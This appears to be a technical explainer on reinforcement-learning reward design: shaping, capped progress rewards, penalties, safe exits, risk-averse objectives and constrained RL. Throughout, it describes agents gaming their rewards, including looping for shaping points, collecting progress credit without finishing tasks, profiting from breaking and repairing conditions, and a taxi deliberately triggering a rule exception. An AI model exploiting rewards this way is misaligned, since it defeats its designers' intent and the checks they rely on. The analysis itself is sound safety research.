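Designers mostly use shaping to speed up learning, but it can easily go wrong. Suppose a simulated bicycle loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching a goal a few steps to its right. To guide it, the designer adds 3 points for every step to the right. A step right now earns a net 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1 point. Without discounting, the bicycle earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

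Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, use this example and quote Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who ran into the problem in practice. They rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar fault in a robot footballer that gets an extra reward for touching the ball. It vibrates against the ball and never tries to score.

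Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such faults to the form of the added reward. Their alternative gives each state a score Φ, called its potential, and pays the agent the discounted change in that score. For a move from state s to state s′, the added term is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step to the right, a step right earns an extra 3 points and a step back loses them again. Over a longer path, each intermediate potential appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. From a first state s₀ to a last state s_T, the added terms have a discounted total of

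γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If every episode ends at a potential of zero, the shaping rewards total −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by that state's potential.

Suppose the delivery robot has a potential of 7 when it chooses between the quiet streets and the market square. Under its original reward, the quiet streets score −10 and the square scores −6. Shaping subtracts 7 from both, giving −17 and −13, so the robot still takes the square. The drone would also keep restarting its failing motor near the ground, whatever potential the designer assigned to each height.

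Shaping can still help an agent learn. Klassen notes that if each state's potential equalled its true value, every state in the shaped task would have a value of zero, which would make learning easy. A designer can try to approximate these true values. In one grid world from the 1999 paper, moves succeed 80 per cent of the time and the agent loses 1 point per move, so a reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

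*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as adding the potentials to the agent's initial value estimates. Better initial estimates might help an agent that gambles only because it hasn't yet learned how good the safe action is. If the gamble has the highest expected reward, they may only help the agent discover the gamble sooner.

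*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) also proves a converse, that any other kind of added term might change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this proof makes an assumption about how states can follow one another. They also say that Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the original result to potentials that change over time. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes every change to a reward that preserves the best policies in a given task. A designer who wants to remove a gamble needs a reward change outside that set.

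### When the terms don't cancel

A small mistake in reward shaping can lead an agent to take a gamble that it would have avoided under the original reward. Suppose the designer has corrected the delivery robot's collision penalty to −100. The quiet streets score −10 and the square −20, so the robot takes the quiet streets. To make the robot punctual, the designer adds a potential of −1 for each minute of lateness, but forgets to reset the potential to zero when the episode ends.

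The quiet streets make the robot 15 minutes late, so they now score −25. In the square, the robot either arrives on time or crashes before the deadline, so the square still scores −20 and the robot chooses it. If the potential returned to zero at the end, the last step would add back the 15 points and the robot would choose the quiet streets again (our arithmetic).

Leaving out the γ causes a different problem. Suppose the shaping reward is the plain change in potential, while the agent discounts its rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step. An agent that gains 10 points of potential and loses them ten steps later still ends up 4 points ahead, because the later loss counts for only 6. Including the γ subtracts a little reward on every step the agent holds potential, which removes this gain.

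### Profit from breaking and repairing

Capping the shaping rewards also stops them from cancelling. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, capped these rewards when training language models on multi-step tasks, such as fetching objects in a simulated house (ALFWorld) or buying a specified product from a simulated shop (WebShop). Their method splits each task into conditions, some of which are prerequisites for others. After an episode, a second language model marks the steps at which the agent met, broke or repaired a condition.

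The potential is the average credit across all the conditions. A condition the agent has met earns full credit, or less if one of its prerequisites is broken. The agent's reward for each step is the change in potential, but in most runs no step could gain or lose more than 0.3.

Suppose the agent has met three conditions in a chain, each a prerequisite for the next. It then breaks the first condition, repairs it, and shows that it is met again. The table gives our calculations with the paper's default settings.

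| Step | Potential afterwards | Change | Reward after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the first condition | 0.17 | −0.83 | −0.30 |
| Repair it | 0.67 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| Meet it again | 1.00 | +0.33 | +0.30 |
| Total | | 0 | +0.30 |

The agent ends where it started but gains 0.3, because the cap removes most of a large loss and much less of the smaller gains that follow. If it met the condition again in a single step, it would receive 0.3 only once and have no net gain.

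A capped loss also encourages gambles directly, as any bounded penalty does. An action with a 60 per cent chance of raising the potential by 0.3 and a 40 per cent chance of lowering it by 0.8 lowers it by 0.14 on average, but the cap makes this look like an average gain of 0.06 (our arithmetic).

Chen and colleagues acknowledged the loophole and checked whether their agents had exploited it. Only 1.2–1.5 per cent of the 57,600 training episodes on the household tasks contained a break followed by a repair, and that share did not rise steadily during training. On average, the cap removed slightly more reward than it added. To gain from the loophole, an agent would have to break things on purpose many times, a strategy that may be hard to discover in training runs of 150 steps.

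However, the cap seems to have reduced performance in the simulated shop. A small model completed 63.0 per cent of purchases with capped shaping, 67.7 per cent with uncapped shaping and 65.9 per cent with no shaping. These figures come from single training runs. Chen and colleagues also wrote a version that carries any amount above the cap forward to later steps, which would close the loophole in a long enough episode, but they did not use it in their reported experiments.

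### Rewarding progress or penalising setbacks alone

In an earlier experiment on the household tasks, Chen and colleagues either rewarded only progress or penalised only setbacks. With progress rewards alone, the number of rewarded events per episode doubled from 8.6 to 17.3 between the first and second halves of training, while the success rate fell from 17 to 14 per cent. The agent was collecting progress rewards without finishing more tasks, much like the bicycle agent that rode in circles. With penalties alone, success stayed near 3 per cent and the agent made little progress. Combining rewards and penalties avoided both failures.

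Another, simpler reward gave the agent credit for every step before its first mistake. In the shop, the average task score was 42 points lower than with the ordinary reward, because the agent could earn credit by browsing without buying anything.

The full method did improve results on several tasks. After 500 training steps, a small model succeeded at 96.9 per cent of the household tasks, compared with 86.9 per cent for the same model trained without the shaping. But the method depends on how reliably the second model identifies breaks and repairs. When it labelled the same 1,000 failed episodes twice, agreement between the two sets of labels was 0.84 for conditions met, 0.68 for breaks and only 0.59 for repairs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

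Even without the cap, this method differs from potential-based shaping, because the potential doesn't return to zero at the end of the episode. The rewards add up to the final potential, so a failed episode scores more if the agent leaves most of its work intact. This could discourage risky recovery, since failed episodes would otherwise all score the same.

Suppose an agent has met three of four independent conditions. It can stop, or take an action with a 10 per cent chance of completing the task and a 90 per cent chance of undoing everything. Under a pass-or-fail reward, stopping scores 0 and the gamble scores 0.1 on average. If the reward adds the final potential, stopping scores 0.75 and the gamble averages 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the agent stops (our arithmetic). Chen and colleagues did not test gambles like this, and their algorithm scales the two rewards separately, so the actual trade-off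 would differ. Partial credit is also appropriate only if unfinished work has some value to the designer.

### Grading failures by severity

If the agent can't avoid failing, the designer can at least penalise severe failures more heavily. The drone at 10 metres overshoots ground level by 6 metres if it descends steadily. If it restarts its motor, it overshoots by 40 metres when the restart fails (a 60 per cent chance) and by 8 metres when it works. Under the fixed penalty of 100,000, the restart was still better by about 5,400 points.

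Suppose the designer replaces the fixed penalty with a charge of c points per metre of overshoot. With a discount factor of 0.95, the steady descent scores −16 − 5.7c. The restart, followed by a steady descent if it works, scores −35.3 − 25.4c. The steady descent is now better than the restart for any positive c.

The designer may want to keep the fixed penalty, since otherwise a gentle crash would carry almost no penalty. The added penalty per metre of overshoot then has to outweigh the 5,400 points the agent gains from delay. At 10 metres, this takes more than about 274 points per metre, and 280 is enough to make a steady descent the best policy at every height (our arithmetic). At 280, a crash with a 40-metre overshoot loses the agent 111,200 points instead of 100,000, so the penalty doesn't have to rise very steeply.

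The penalty has to keep rising with overshoot, though. If the designer stopped counting overshoot at 10 metres, the penalty per metre would have to exceed about 2,070 points. If the designer stopped counting at 6 metres, all three crashes would receive the same penalty, and no penalty per metre would be large enough.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of a collision penalty for driving that grows with the square of the car's speed. The penalty is x(v² + 0.5), where v is the speed at impact and x sets the scale. The 0.5 ensures that even a collision at almost no speed is penalised. The self-play driving reward described earlier also depends on speed, but in proportion to 1 + 0.1v.

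The difference can change what a car should do in an emergency. Suppose the car will certainly hit a pedestrian at 5 metres per second if it brakes. If it swerves, it has an even chance of missing the pedestrian or hitting them at 15 metres per second. The table gives the average penalty for each action with the scale set to 1. The last row instead uses Porav and Newman's estimate of a pedestrian's injury risk. We calculated all the values in the table.

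| Penalty for a collision | Brake | Swerve | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 0.5 | swerve |
| 1 + 0.1v | 1.5 | 1.25 | swerve |
| v² + 0.5 | 25.5 | 112.75 | brake |
| Injury risk | 0.5% | 5.8% | brake |

A penalty that grows with speed can therefore still favour the wrong action if it grows too slowly. The designer has to compare the penalty with the actual harm at each speed.

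Porav and Newman's simulations, described earlier, suggest that grading can reduce injuries, but its effect on risky recovery remains an inference from the arithmetic.

Severity can also be difficult to measure. Speed doesn't show what was hit, so some rewards in the review include separate penalties for pedestrians, vehicles and fixed obstacles. Others use collision damage, which is practical only in a simulator.

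Another side effect is that minor failures may be penalised too lightly. With x = 1, a bump at 1 metre per second loses the car 1.5 points. A car that earns 1 point per kilometre could have such a bump every 1.5 kilometres and still break even. Replacing the 0.5 with a larger constant would prevent this. The review also recommends a continuous penalty for risky driving, such as one that increases as the time to a possible collision gets shorter, because with a collision penalty alone, a near miss scores the same as a safe trip.

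### Giving the agent a safe exit

Severity grading helps the agent choose between failures. A safe exit gives it another option, such as landing by parachute or calling a human operator, at a known cost of E points. If the gamble succeeds with probability p and scores S, and otherwise loses F, the exit is better when

E < (1 − p)F − pS.

The robot loses an average of 6 points by crossing the market square, so it will choose any alternative that loses fewer. Suppose a remote operator can take over and complete the delivery on time for $8, which is cheaper for the company than either the quiet streets ($10) or the square ($20). If the designer sets the penalty for calling the operator at 8 points to match the price, the robot will still cross the square. It will call the operator only if the collision penalty is also corrected, which lowers the square's average score from −6 to −20.

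If the designer can't correct the collision penalty, they can instead subsidise the exit by charging only 5 points for it. The robot then stays out of the square, but it also calls the operator when a delay would cost the company only $6 or $7, so the company pays $8 each time to avoid a smaller loss. Charging both the exit and the failure at their true cost prevents this.

A cap on losses makes it harder to set the payment for exiting. In the last round of the coin game, an agent with $1 gains $4.50 on average from the gamble, so exiting would have to pay more than $4.50 to be the better choice. An agent with a larger budget would need less, so the right payment depends on the agent's budget.

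An agent may overuse a safe exit if the penalty for taking it is too small. The review describes an example from Knox and colleagues in which a car crashes into an obstacle blocking the road because the penalties for waiting add up to more than the collision penalty. Suppose, using our own illustrative numbers, that the car loses 1 point for each second it waits and 50 points for a collision, which ends the episode. Without discounting, crashing scores better than waiting more than 50 seconds. If the car can instead end the episode by calling for help, with a penalty of 20 points, it has no reason to crash. However, it will also call for help whenever it expects to wait more than 20 seconds, perhaps at an ordinary red light.

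Discounting can have the opposite effect and make the agent exit too late. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for exiting and 1,000 for failing, and the discount factor is 0.95. Waiting one step reduces the discounted exit penalty to 95 points. The agent will therefore wait if the chance of failing during that step is below about 0.6 per cent, even if waiting has no other benefit (our arithmetic).

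The closest tests of a safe exit are the earlier abstention experiments, in which wrong answers fell sharply but some models stopped answering altogether.

Chen and colleagues found related problems in a task where a model could search for information before answering a question. They added two rewards, one for progress in the search and one that rewarded supported answers and penalised the model for not giving one. With the answer reward alone, the model stopped searching and got 24.6 per cent of the questions right, compared with 39.5 per cent under the ordinary reward. With the progress reward alone, it eventually made three searches on every question and never answered. With both, it got 41.6 per cent right. Unlike a safe exit, an answer may be wrong, but the results show how sensitive an agent can be to the relative rewards for stopping and continuing.

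### Penalising dangerous actions

The designer can also penalise the dangerous action itself, whether or not it leads to harm. This works even if the agent's reward leaves out most of the damage. At the market square, the robot has a 20 per cent chance of causing a collision, and its penalty of 30 for a collision is $70 less than the true cost. An extra penalty of 0.2 × 70 = 14 points for entering the square covers the average shortfall. Entering the square then scores −20, which matches the operator's expected loss (our arithmetic).

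The penalty for entering the square should depend on the risk of a collision. If the square is nearly empty and the chance of a collision is only 2 per cent, the penalty should be 1.4 points. A fixed penalty of 14 points would keep the robot out when crossing was worthwhile, and would be too small when the square was unusually crowded.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested penalties of this kind on language models. The method keeps the usual reward for completing the task and adds a program that checks every action against fixed rules. Actions that break a rule, such as destructively deleting files, receive a penalty, while actions that meet an obligation, such as reading a file before changing it, earn a small credit.

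They argue that software can often detect a bad action more reliably than it can judge progress. The penalty can also provide a training signal when the outcome reward can't. If four attempts at a task all fail, the outcome reward gives GRPO no signal, but if two of them deleted files, penalising those two makes deletion less likely.

The main test used TerminalBench, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands on a real computer system. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, five times with the penalty and five times without.

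| | Outcome reward only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |

The penalties greatly reduced harmful actions, and not because the model did less. The difference in completed tasks was small compared with the variation between runs. But the model rarely succeeded under either reward, so the test can't show whether penalties would make a more capable model less successful.

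Models trained on the outcome alone completed most of the simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. With the full method, rule-breaking fell close to zero and success remained high.

### How penalties lead to inaction

Li and Shi propose four rules for designing these penalties. The first is to penalise specific actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps. The second is to keep the outcome reward as the agent's main reason to act. The third is to pair each penalty with a credit for the safe alternative. The fourth is to make sure the agent tries that alternative during training and can't earn the credit by some trick.

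An experiment on mathematical proofs shows why the outcome reward matters. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model three times with a penalty for each faulty proof step and no other reward. Its success rate fell to about zero every time, because a model can avoid every penalty by attempting nothing. When they added a credit for progress, the model still collapsed in two of three runs but reached a 100% success rate in the third. No run collapsed when they used rewards without penalties.

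Badly chosen rules can have the same effect. In a simulation of airline customer service, researchers added general rules such as confirming before acting. The model soon learned to avoid the actions the rules applied to and stopped doing useful work. Rules taken from the airline's policy avoided this collapse, but on average the model did no better than with the outcome reward alone. These rules could be used to identify forbidden changes to a booking, but not which of the permitted changes the customer wanted.

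The fourth rule also applies to safe exits, because an agent that never tries an exit can't learn what it is worth. In one task, the model had to read an access file and request permission before it could change a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but changed nothing. The model never read the access file during training, so none of the rewards had any effect. After the researchers gave it one scripted demonstration, it learned to complete the task every time.

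Li and Shi also tried letting a copy of the model judge violations instead of using fixed rules. This judge caught every violation but also flagged some actions that were not violations, and models trained on its penalties completed no tasks. With the fixed rules, the average success rate over three runs was 33 per cent, with a standard deviation of 47 points. Those figures fit one run that succeeded completely and two that failed, so the advantage of fixed rules may have come from a single run.

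Most of these rules concern harm that doesn't affect whether the agent completes its task. Risky recovery is a harder case, because the dangerous action raises the agent's expected reward. Li and Shi recommend phasing out the penalties once the model reliably follows the rules. That may be safe when breaking a rule brings no advantage, but if gambling still maximises expected reward without the penalty, further training could bring it back. In that case, the penalty would have to stay for as long as the agent keeps learning.

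### Choosing a method

The methods address different causes, so the right choice depends on why gambling has a higher expected return. A designer can also combine them, for example by giving the drone both a parachute and a penalty that increases with the force of a crash.

| Method | Cause it addresses | Evidence | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Slow learning, but not a faulty reward | Proof that the best policy stays the same | May help the agent learn the gamble sooner |
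| Credit for partial progress | Flat region below the target | Higher success on some tasks, but no test of gambling | Progress without completion; profit from repairs if changes have a cap |
| Severity-graded penalty | Same penalty for mild and severe failures | Lower injury risk in 11 of 24 simulated driving cases, higher in two | Minor failures may become too cheap; severity is hard to measure |
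| Safe exit | No acceptable alternative to the gamble | Fewer wrong answers from language models that could abstain | Quitting too early, or waiting too long |
| Penalty on a dangerous action | Harm missing from the outcome reward | About a sixth as many violations in computer tasks, with success near the floor | Inaction; may prevent justified risks |

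## Do risk-averse objectives and cost limits prevent it?

A designer can change the objective instead of reshaping the reward, so that the agent maximises something other than its average return or must keep harm within a limit. Both approaches remove some gambles, but neither accounts for damage that isn't included in the reward or the limit.

### The average of the worst outcomes

One common risk-averse objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst share α of episodes. It covers the worst fifth of episodes when α = 20 per cent and becomes the ordinary average when α = 100 per cent.

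Under the delivery robot's original reward, the market square has a better average than the quiet streets (−6 against −10). But with α = 50 per cent, the objective averages only the worst half of the crossings. In 100 crossings of the square, that half consists of the 20 collisions, at −30 each, and 30 of the safe arrivals, at 0. Their average is −12, which is worse than −10, so the robot takes the quiet streets. It does the same for any α below 60 per cent (our arithmetic). In this example, risk aversion compensates for a collision penalty that is too small.

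A related measure, value at risk, is the return at the boundary of the worst share of outcomes. It doesn't measure the size of losses beyond that boundary, as *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014) points out. If an action has a 4 per cent chance of losing $10,000 and otherwise loses nothing, its value at risk at the 5 per cent level is zero, but its CVaR is −$8,000.

### Shortfall below a threshold

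CVaR can also be written as

CVaR = max over b of {b − E[max(b − R, 0)]/α},

where R is the return and b is a threshold. The average inside the formula is the expected shortfall, the average amount by which the return falls below b. Once b is fixed, maximising CVaR means minimising this shortfall.

As under prospect theory, the agent needs to know its running total. According to *Beyond CVaR* (2025), Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that adding this total to the state is enough to find the best policy. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) calls the running total the agent's "stock". After each reward r, the stock c becomes (c + r)/γ. Dividing by the discount factor γ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones.

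Minimising the shortfall below a threshold differs from maximising the chance of reaching it. Suppose the threshold is 0 and every option is losing.

| Option | Chance of reaching 0 | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 10 for certain | 0% | 10 |
| Even chance of 0 or −25 | 50% | 12.5 |

An agent that minimises expected shortfall takes the certain loss where one rewarded for reaching a target would gamble. Under this objective, the trading agent with $25 and a target of $100 would also stop, because its shortfall would be $75 if it stopped and would average $84 under bold play (our arithmetic). Value at risk doesn't offer this protection. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) optimises it by solving a problem about the probability of reaching a goal.

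### Risk aversion after bad luck

If every possible outcome is below the threshold, each point lost adds one point to the shortfall, so the agent is risk-neutral. Unlike an agent with an S-shaped utility, it has no special incentive to win back losses, but it also no longer has the extra caution that had compensated for a faulty reward.

Suppose the robot maximises CVaR with α = 50 per cent and, before choosing a route, has a 10 per cent chance of a puncture that loses it 20 points. The best threshold is then −10. The table shows our calculations of the expected shortfall below that threshold.

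| Situation | Quiet streets | Market square | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No puncture, collision penalty 30 | 0 | 4 | quiet streets |
| Puncture, collision penalty 30 | 20 | 16 | market square |
| Puncture, collision penalty 100 | 20 | 30 | quiet streets |

The puncture doesn't change the penalties on either route from that point on, yet it makes the robot cross the square. Correcting the collision penalty prevents this, so the risk-averse objective isn't a substitute for an accurate reward.

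A poor position can also score as safe on a risk measure because the agent has little left to lose. In *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning*, Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019) consider a gambler who wins or loses $1 on each fair bet and stops when the money runs out. They write that limiting the variance, or optimising value at risk or CVaR, is arguably a disadvantage for this gambler, because the variance is low near bankruptcy.

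Over ten bets, a gambler with $1 has a 75 per cent chance of going bankrupt, and the variance of her final sum is about 4. A gambler with $20 can't go bankrupt in ten bets, but her variance is 10, so judging risk by variance makes the first gambler look safer. CVaR has the same flaw if it counts only future gains and losses. In the worst fifth of outcomes, the first gambler loses $1 and the second loses about $4.40 on average (our arithmetic).

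### Indifference above the threshold

Expected shortfall ignores differences between outcomes above the threshold. With a threshold of 0, a certain gain of 50 points and an even chance of 0 or 60 both have an expected shortfall of zero. The agent may take the gamble even though it averages 20 points less.

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) use this property for training in *Return Capping*. They prove that a policy that maximises the average of min(R, C), where R is the return and C is a cap on it, also maximises CVaR if C equals the best policy's value at risk. They estimate that value during training. The cap limits only good returns, so it doesn't hide severe losses.

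One of their tests is a betting game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and wins each of six bets with probability 0.8. Staking everything each time maximises the agent's average result but leaves it with nothing in 74 per cent of games (our arithmetic). An agent that maximises CVaR should bet less. Mead and colleagues report that their method consistently did better than the alternatives across several test environments.

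*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) addresses this indifference. Its method first finds the best possible CVaR, then looks for the policy with the best expected value among those whose cost never exceeds the corresponding worst-case cost. In the example above, the second step would choose the certain 50.

### Why a capped reward can't be repaired this way

An objective based only on returns can't distinguish two outcomes with the same return, such as the bruised shin and the broken hip under the delivery robot's fixed penalty.

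With the trading agent's win-or-lose reward, no choice of α makes the agent prefer to stop, because bold play never scores less than stopping. Bold play fails 84 per cent of the time, so when α is 84 per cent or less, its CVaR is 0, the same as for stopping. When α is larger, bold play has the higher CVaR. The shortfall objective worked earlier only because it measured the shortfall in dollars.

A cap on penalties has the same effect. Suppose the robot is so late that taking the quiet streets costs the operator $35 and scores −35, while heavy crowds have raised the risk of a collision in the square to one in two (our numbers). Crossing the square now costs the operator $50 on average, but the cap keeps its score from falling below −30, so the robot chooses the square at every level of CVaR.

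Identical penalties can also stop the agent from learning. The standard training method for CVaR uses only the worst share of episodes, α, and compares each with the best return in that share. If α is 20 per cent and 30 per cent of early episodes end in a crash that scores exactly −100, every episode used has the same score and the method has no signal to learn from. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the underlying problem "blindness to success", because the agent ignores the episodes in which it did well. Mead and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping the good episodes and setting the cap above the score for doing nothing.

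### Limits on total cost

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its reward while keeping a separate measure of harm, the safety cost, within a limit. The limit usually applies to the average total safety cost per episode. A common training method subtracts λ times the safety cost from the reward and adjusts λ until the average meets the limit. The tenth violation in an episode then reduces the penalised reward by as much as the first, so the agent still has a reason to avoid further harm after a bad start.

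However, an average limit lets the agent choose when to take its risks. Suppose the operator limits collision costs to an average of $10 per trip, and each crossing of the square costs $20 on average. The robot can then cross on half its trips. If half its trips run late, and it loses 15 points by taking the quiet streets on those trips but only 10 on the others, it earns the most by crossing on every late trip and no others. These risky recoveries stay within the limit, even though each one loses the operator an average of $20, compared with $15 for taking the quiet streets (our numbers).

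A yes-or-no constraint does not discourage further violations after the first. If the limit applies to the probability of at least one collision, a second collision in the same episode doesn't affect it. *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2021) instead limits the CVaR of the worst violation in an episode. This accounts for severity, but a later violation still doesn't count unless it is worse than the earlier ones.

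A limit on the CVaR of the total cost avoids this gap, because each further unit of harm still increases the agent's penalty after the total has passed the threshold. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) adds the running cost to the state to apply such a limit.

### Sauté RL and the spent budget

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) is designed to keep every episode within its safety budget, not just the average one. It adds the remaining budget z to the state. An action with safety cost l changes the budget to (z − l)/γ, where γ is here the discount factor for safety costs. Because costs are never negative, an agent that has exceeded its budget can't get back within it.

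While z is zero or more, the agent incurs the ordinary cost of the task. Once z is negative, it incurs a fixed cost n on every step instead. Sootla and colleagues prove that if n is infinite, the best policy always stays within the budget, provided that some policy can do so at a finite cost. In practice, they use a large finite number for n.

This fixed cost is a bounded penalty. Suppose 5 units of budget remain and the safer action will certainly use 6, while another action has a 10 per cent chance of using none and a 90 per cent chance of using 500. The penalty is the same for overspending by 1 unit or by 495, so the agent takes the gamble, even though it uses 450 units on average (our numbers).

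Once the budget is used up, the agent receives the same penalty of n at every step, however much harm it does. It then has no incentive either to gamble or to be careful, and its behaviour depends on whatever happens to remain from its training. If a crash would end the episode, the agent might prefer to crash, because that would stop the penalties. A designer could avoid both problems by adding a penalty for each further unit of harm.

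Sootla and colleagues tested Sauté RL on simulated pendulums, a robot arm and two robots that had to avoid hazards. They trained each policy five times and evaluated most of them on 100 episodes per run. In the first pendulum task, three standard algorithms stayed within the budget in every test episode when combined with Sauté RL. Algorithms that limited the average cost exceeded the budget in some episodes.

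In a harder task with two linked pendulums, agents trained with the average-cost methods met their limit by acting cautiously from some starting positions but not from others. Some of their episodes resembled those of an agent with no safety limit. The method did less well on the robots that had to avoid hazards, where a few episodes exceeded the budget and a few others did badly at the task.

When the researchers removed the remaining budget from the state in the double-pendulum task, the agent used much less of its budget and performed worse, because it had to be careful even when it had plenty left. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of costly episodes, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced a few more, which the researchers attributed to numerical problems in training.

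These results are good evidence that tracking the budget helps an agent stay within it. But they are total costs per episode, so they don't show how an agent acts after it has exceeded the budget.

### Putting violations before reward

A lexicographic objective ranks actions by one criterion and uses the next only to break ties. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) applies this to agents that have to follow rules. The agent learns to estimate each action's expected reward and expected number of future violations. Among the actions with the fewest expected violations, it picks the one with the highest expected reward.

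In the thesis's example, a self-driving taxi detects a customer beside the road. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and stopping there is illegal because a car park is nearby.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |

The taxi drives on at 50 km/h. If the designer instead subtracted a penalty from the reward for each violation, any penalty below 40 would make the taxi stop on the road. If the fare were worth 1,000 points, the penalty would have to exceed 940 to prevent this. Alcaraz rejects the summed penalty because a large enough reward can always outweigh it. He also rejects setting the reward to zero after a violation, because two violations would then be no worse than one. Under the lexicographic rule, an agent that has already committed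 one violation still tries to avoid another.

The rule can still produce a bad gamble if it counts all violations equally. Suppose the taxi can only clip a kerb or swerve, and swerving has a 90 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian and a 10 per cent chance of hitting nothing. Clipping the kerb counts as one violation and swerving as 0.9 on average, so the taxi swerves. Alcaraz allows weights on the rules, which would solve this if the weights reflected the harm. Designers therefore still have to grade violations by severity, even when they separate them from reward.

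Strict priority can also waste a lot of reward, because the agent gives up any amount to avoid the smallest risk of a violation. Even a small error in its estimates can rule out a much better action. Alcaraz therefore tests a version that keeps every action whose expected violations are within a set tolerance of the minimum. With a tolerance of 0.3, an agent would accept 0.2 expected violations to raise its reward from 10 to 15.

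In a simulated taxi task on a 10 × 10 grid, the strict agent broke no rules in its final run and scored 77, close to the best possible violation-free score of 79. In another layout, it did not take a shortcut across the pavement. An agent with a tolerance of 1 took the shortcut and earned more, but committed one violation. The loss of performance from strictness therefore depends on how much the rules restrict the task.

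The taxi also exploited an exception that let it speed when running late, which the rules defined as carrying a passenger in the evening. In a version that removed the penalty for waiting for a passenger, the taxi waited until evening and then drove fast. An exception meant for agents in difficulty can therefore encourage them to get into difficulty deliberately. Alcaraz calls this behaviour "norm avoidance" and proposes tracking whether the agent itself caused a rule to lapse.

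### Testing agents from a poor position

A direct test of these methods would start the same trained agent with different running totals or remaining budgets, including budgets already overspent, and record how often it chose a gamble that was worse on average. The experiments above don't do this. The betting game always starts with 16 tokens, and the taxi always starts in the same corner with no violations. Sootla and colleagues varied the starting budget in one test, but only between 5 and 100 in training and between 40 and 80 in evaluation.

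The agent that Pires and colleagues built would suit such a test, because the designer can set its starting stock. They used this setting to make a single trained agent finish the Atari game Pong with different scores chosen in advance. A researcher could use it to start an agent in debt, then compare its choices under CVaR, an average-cost limit and a fixed penalty for overspending.
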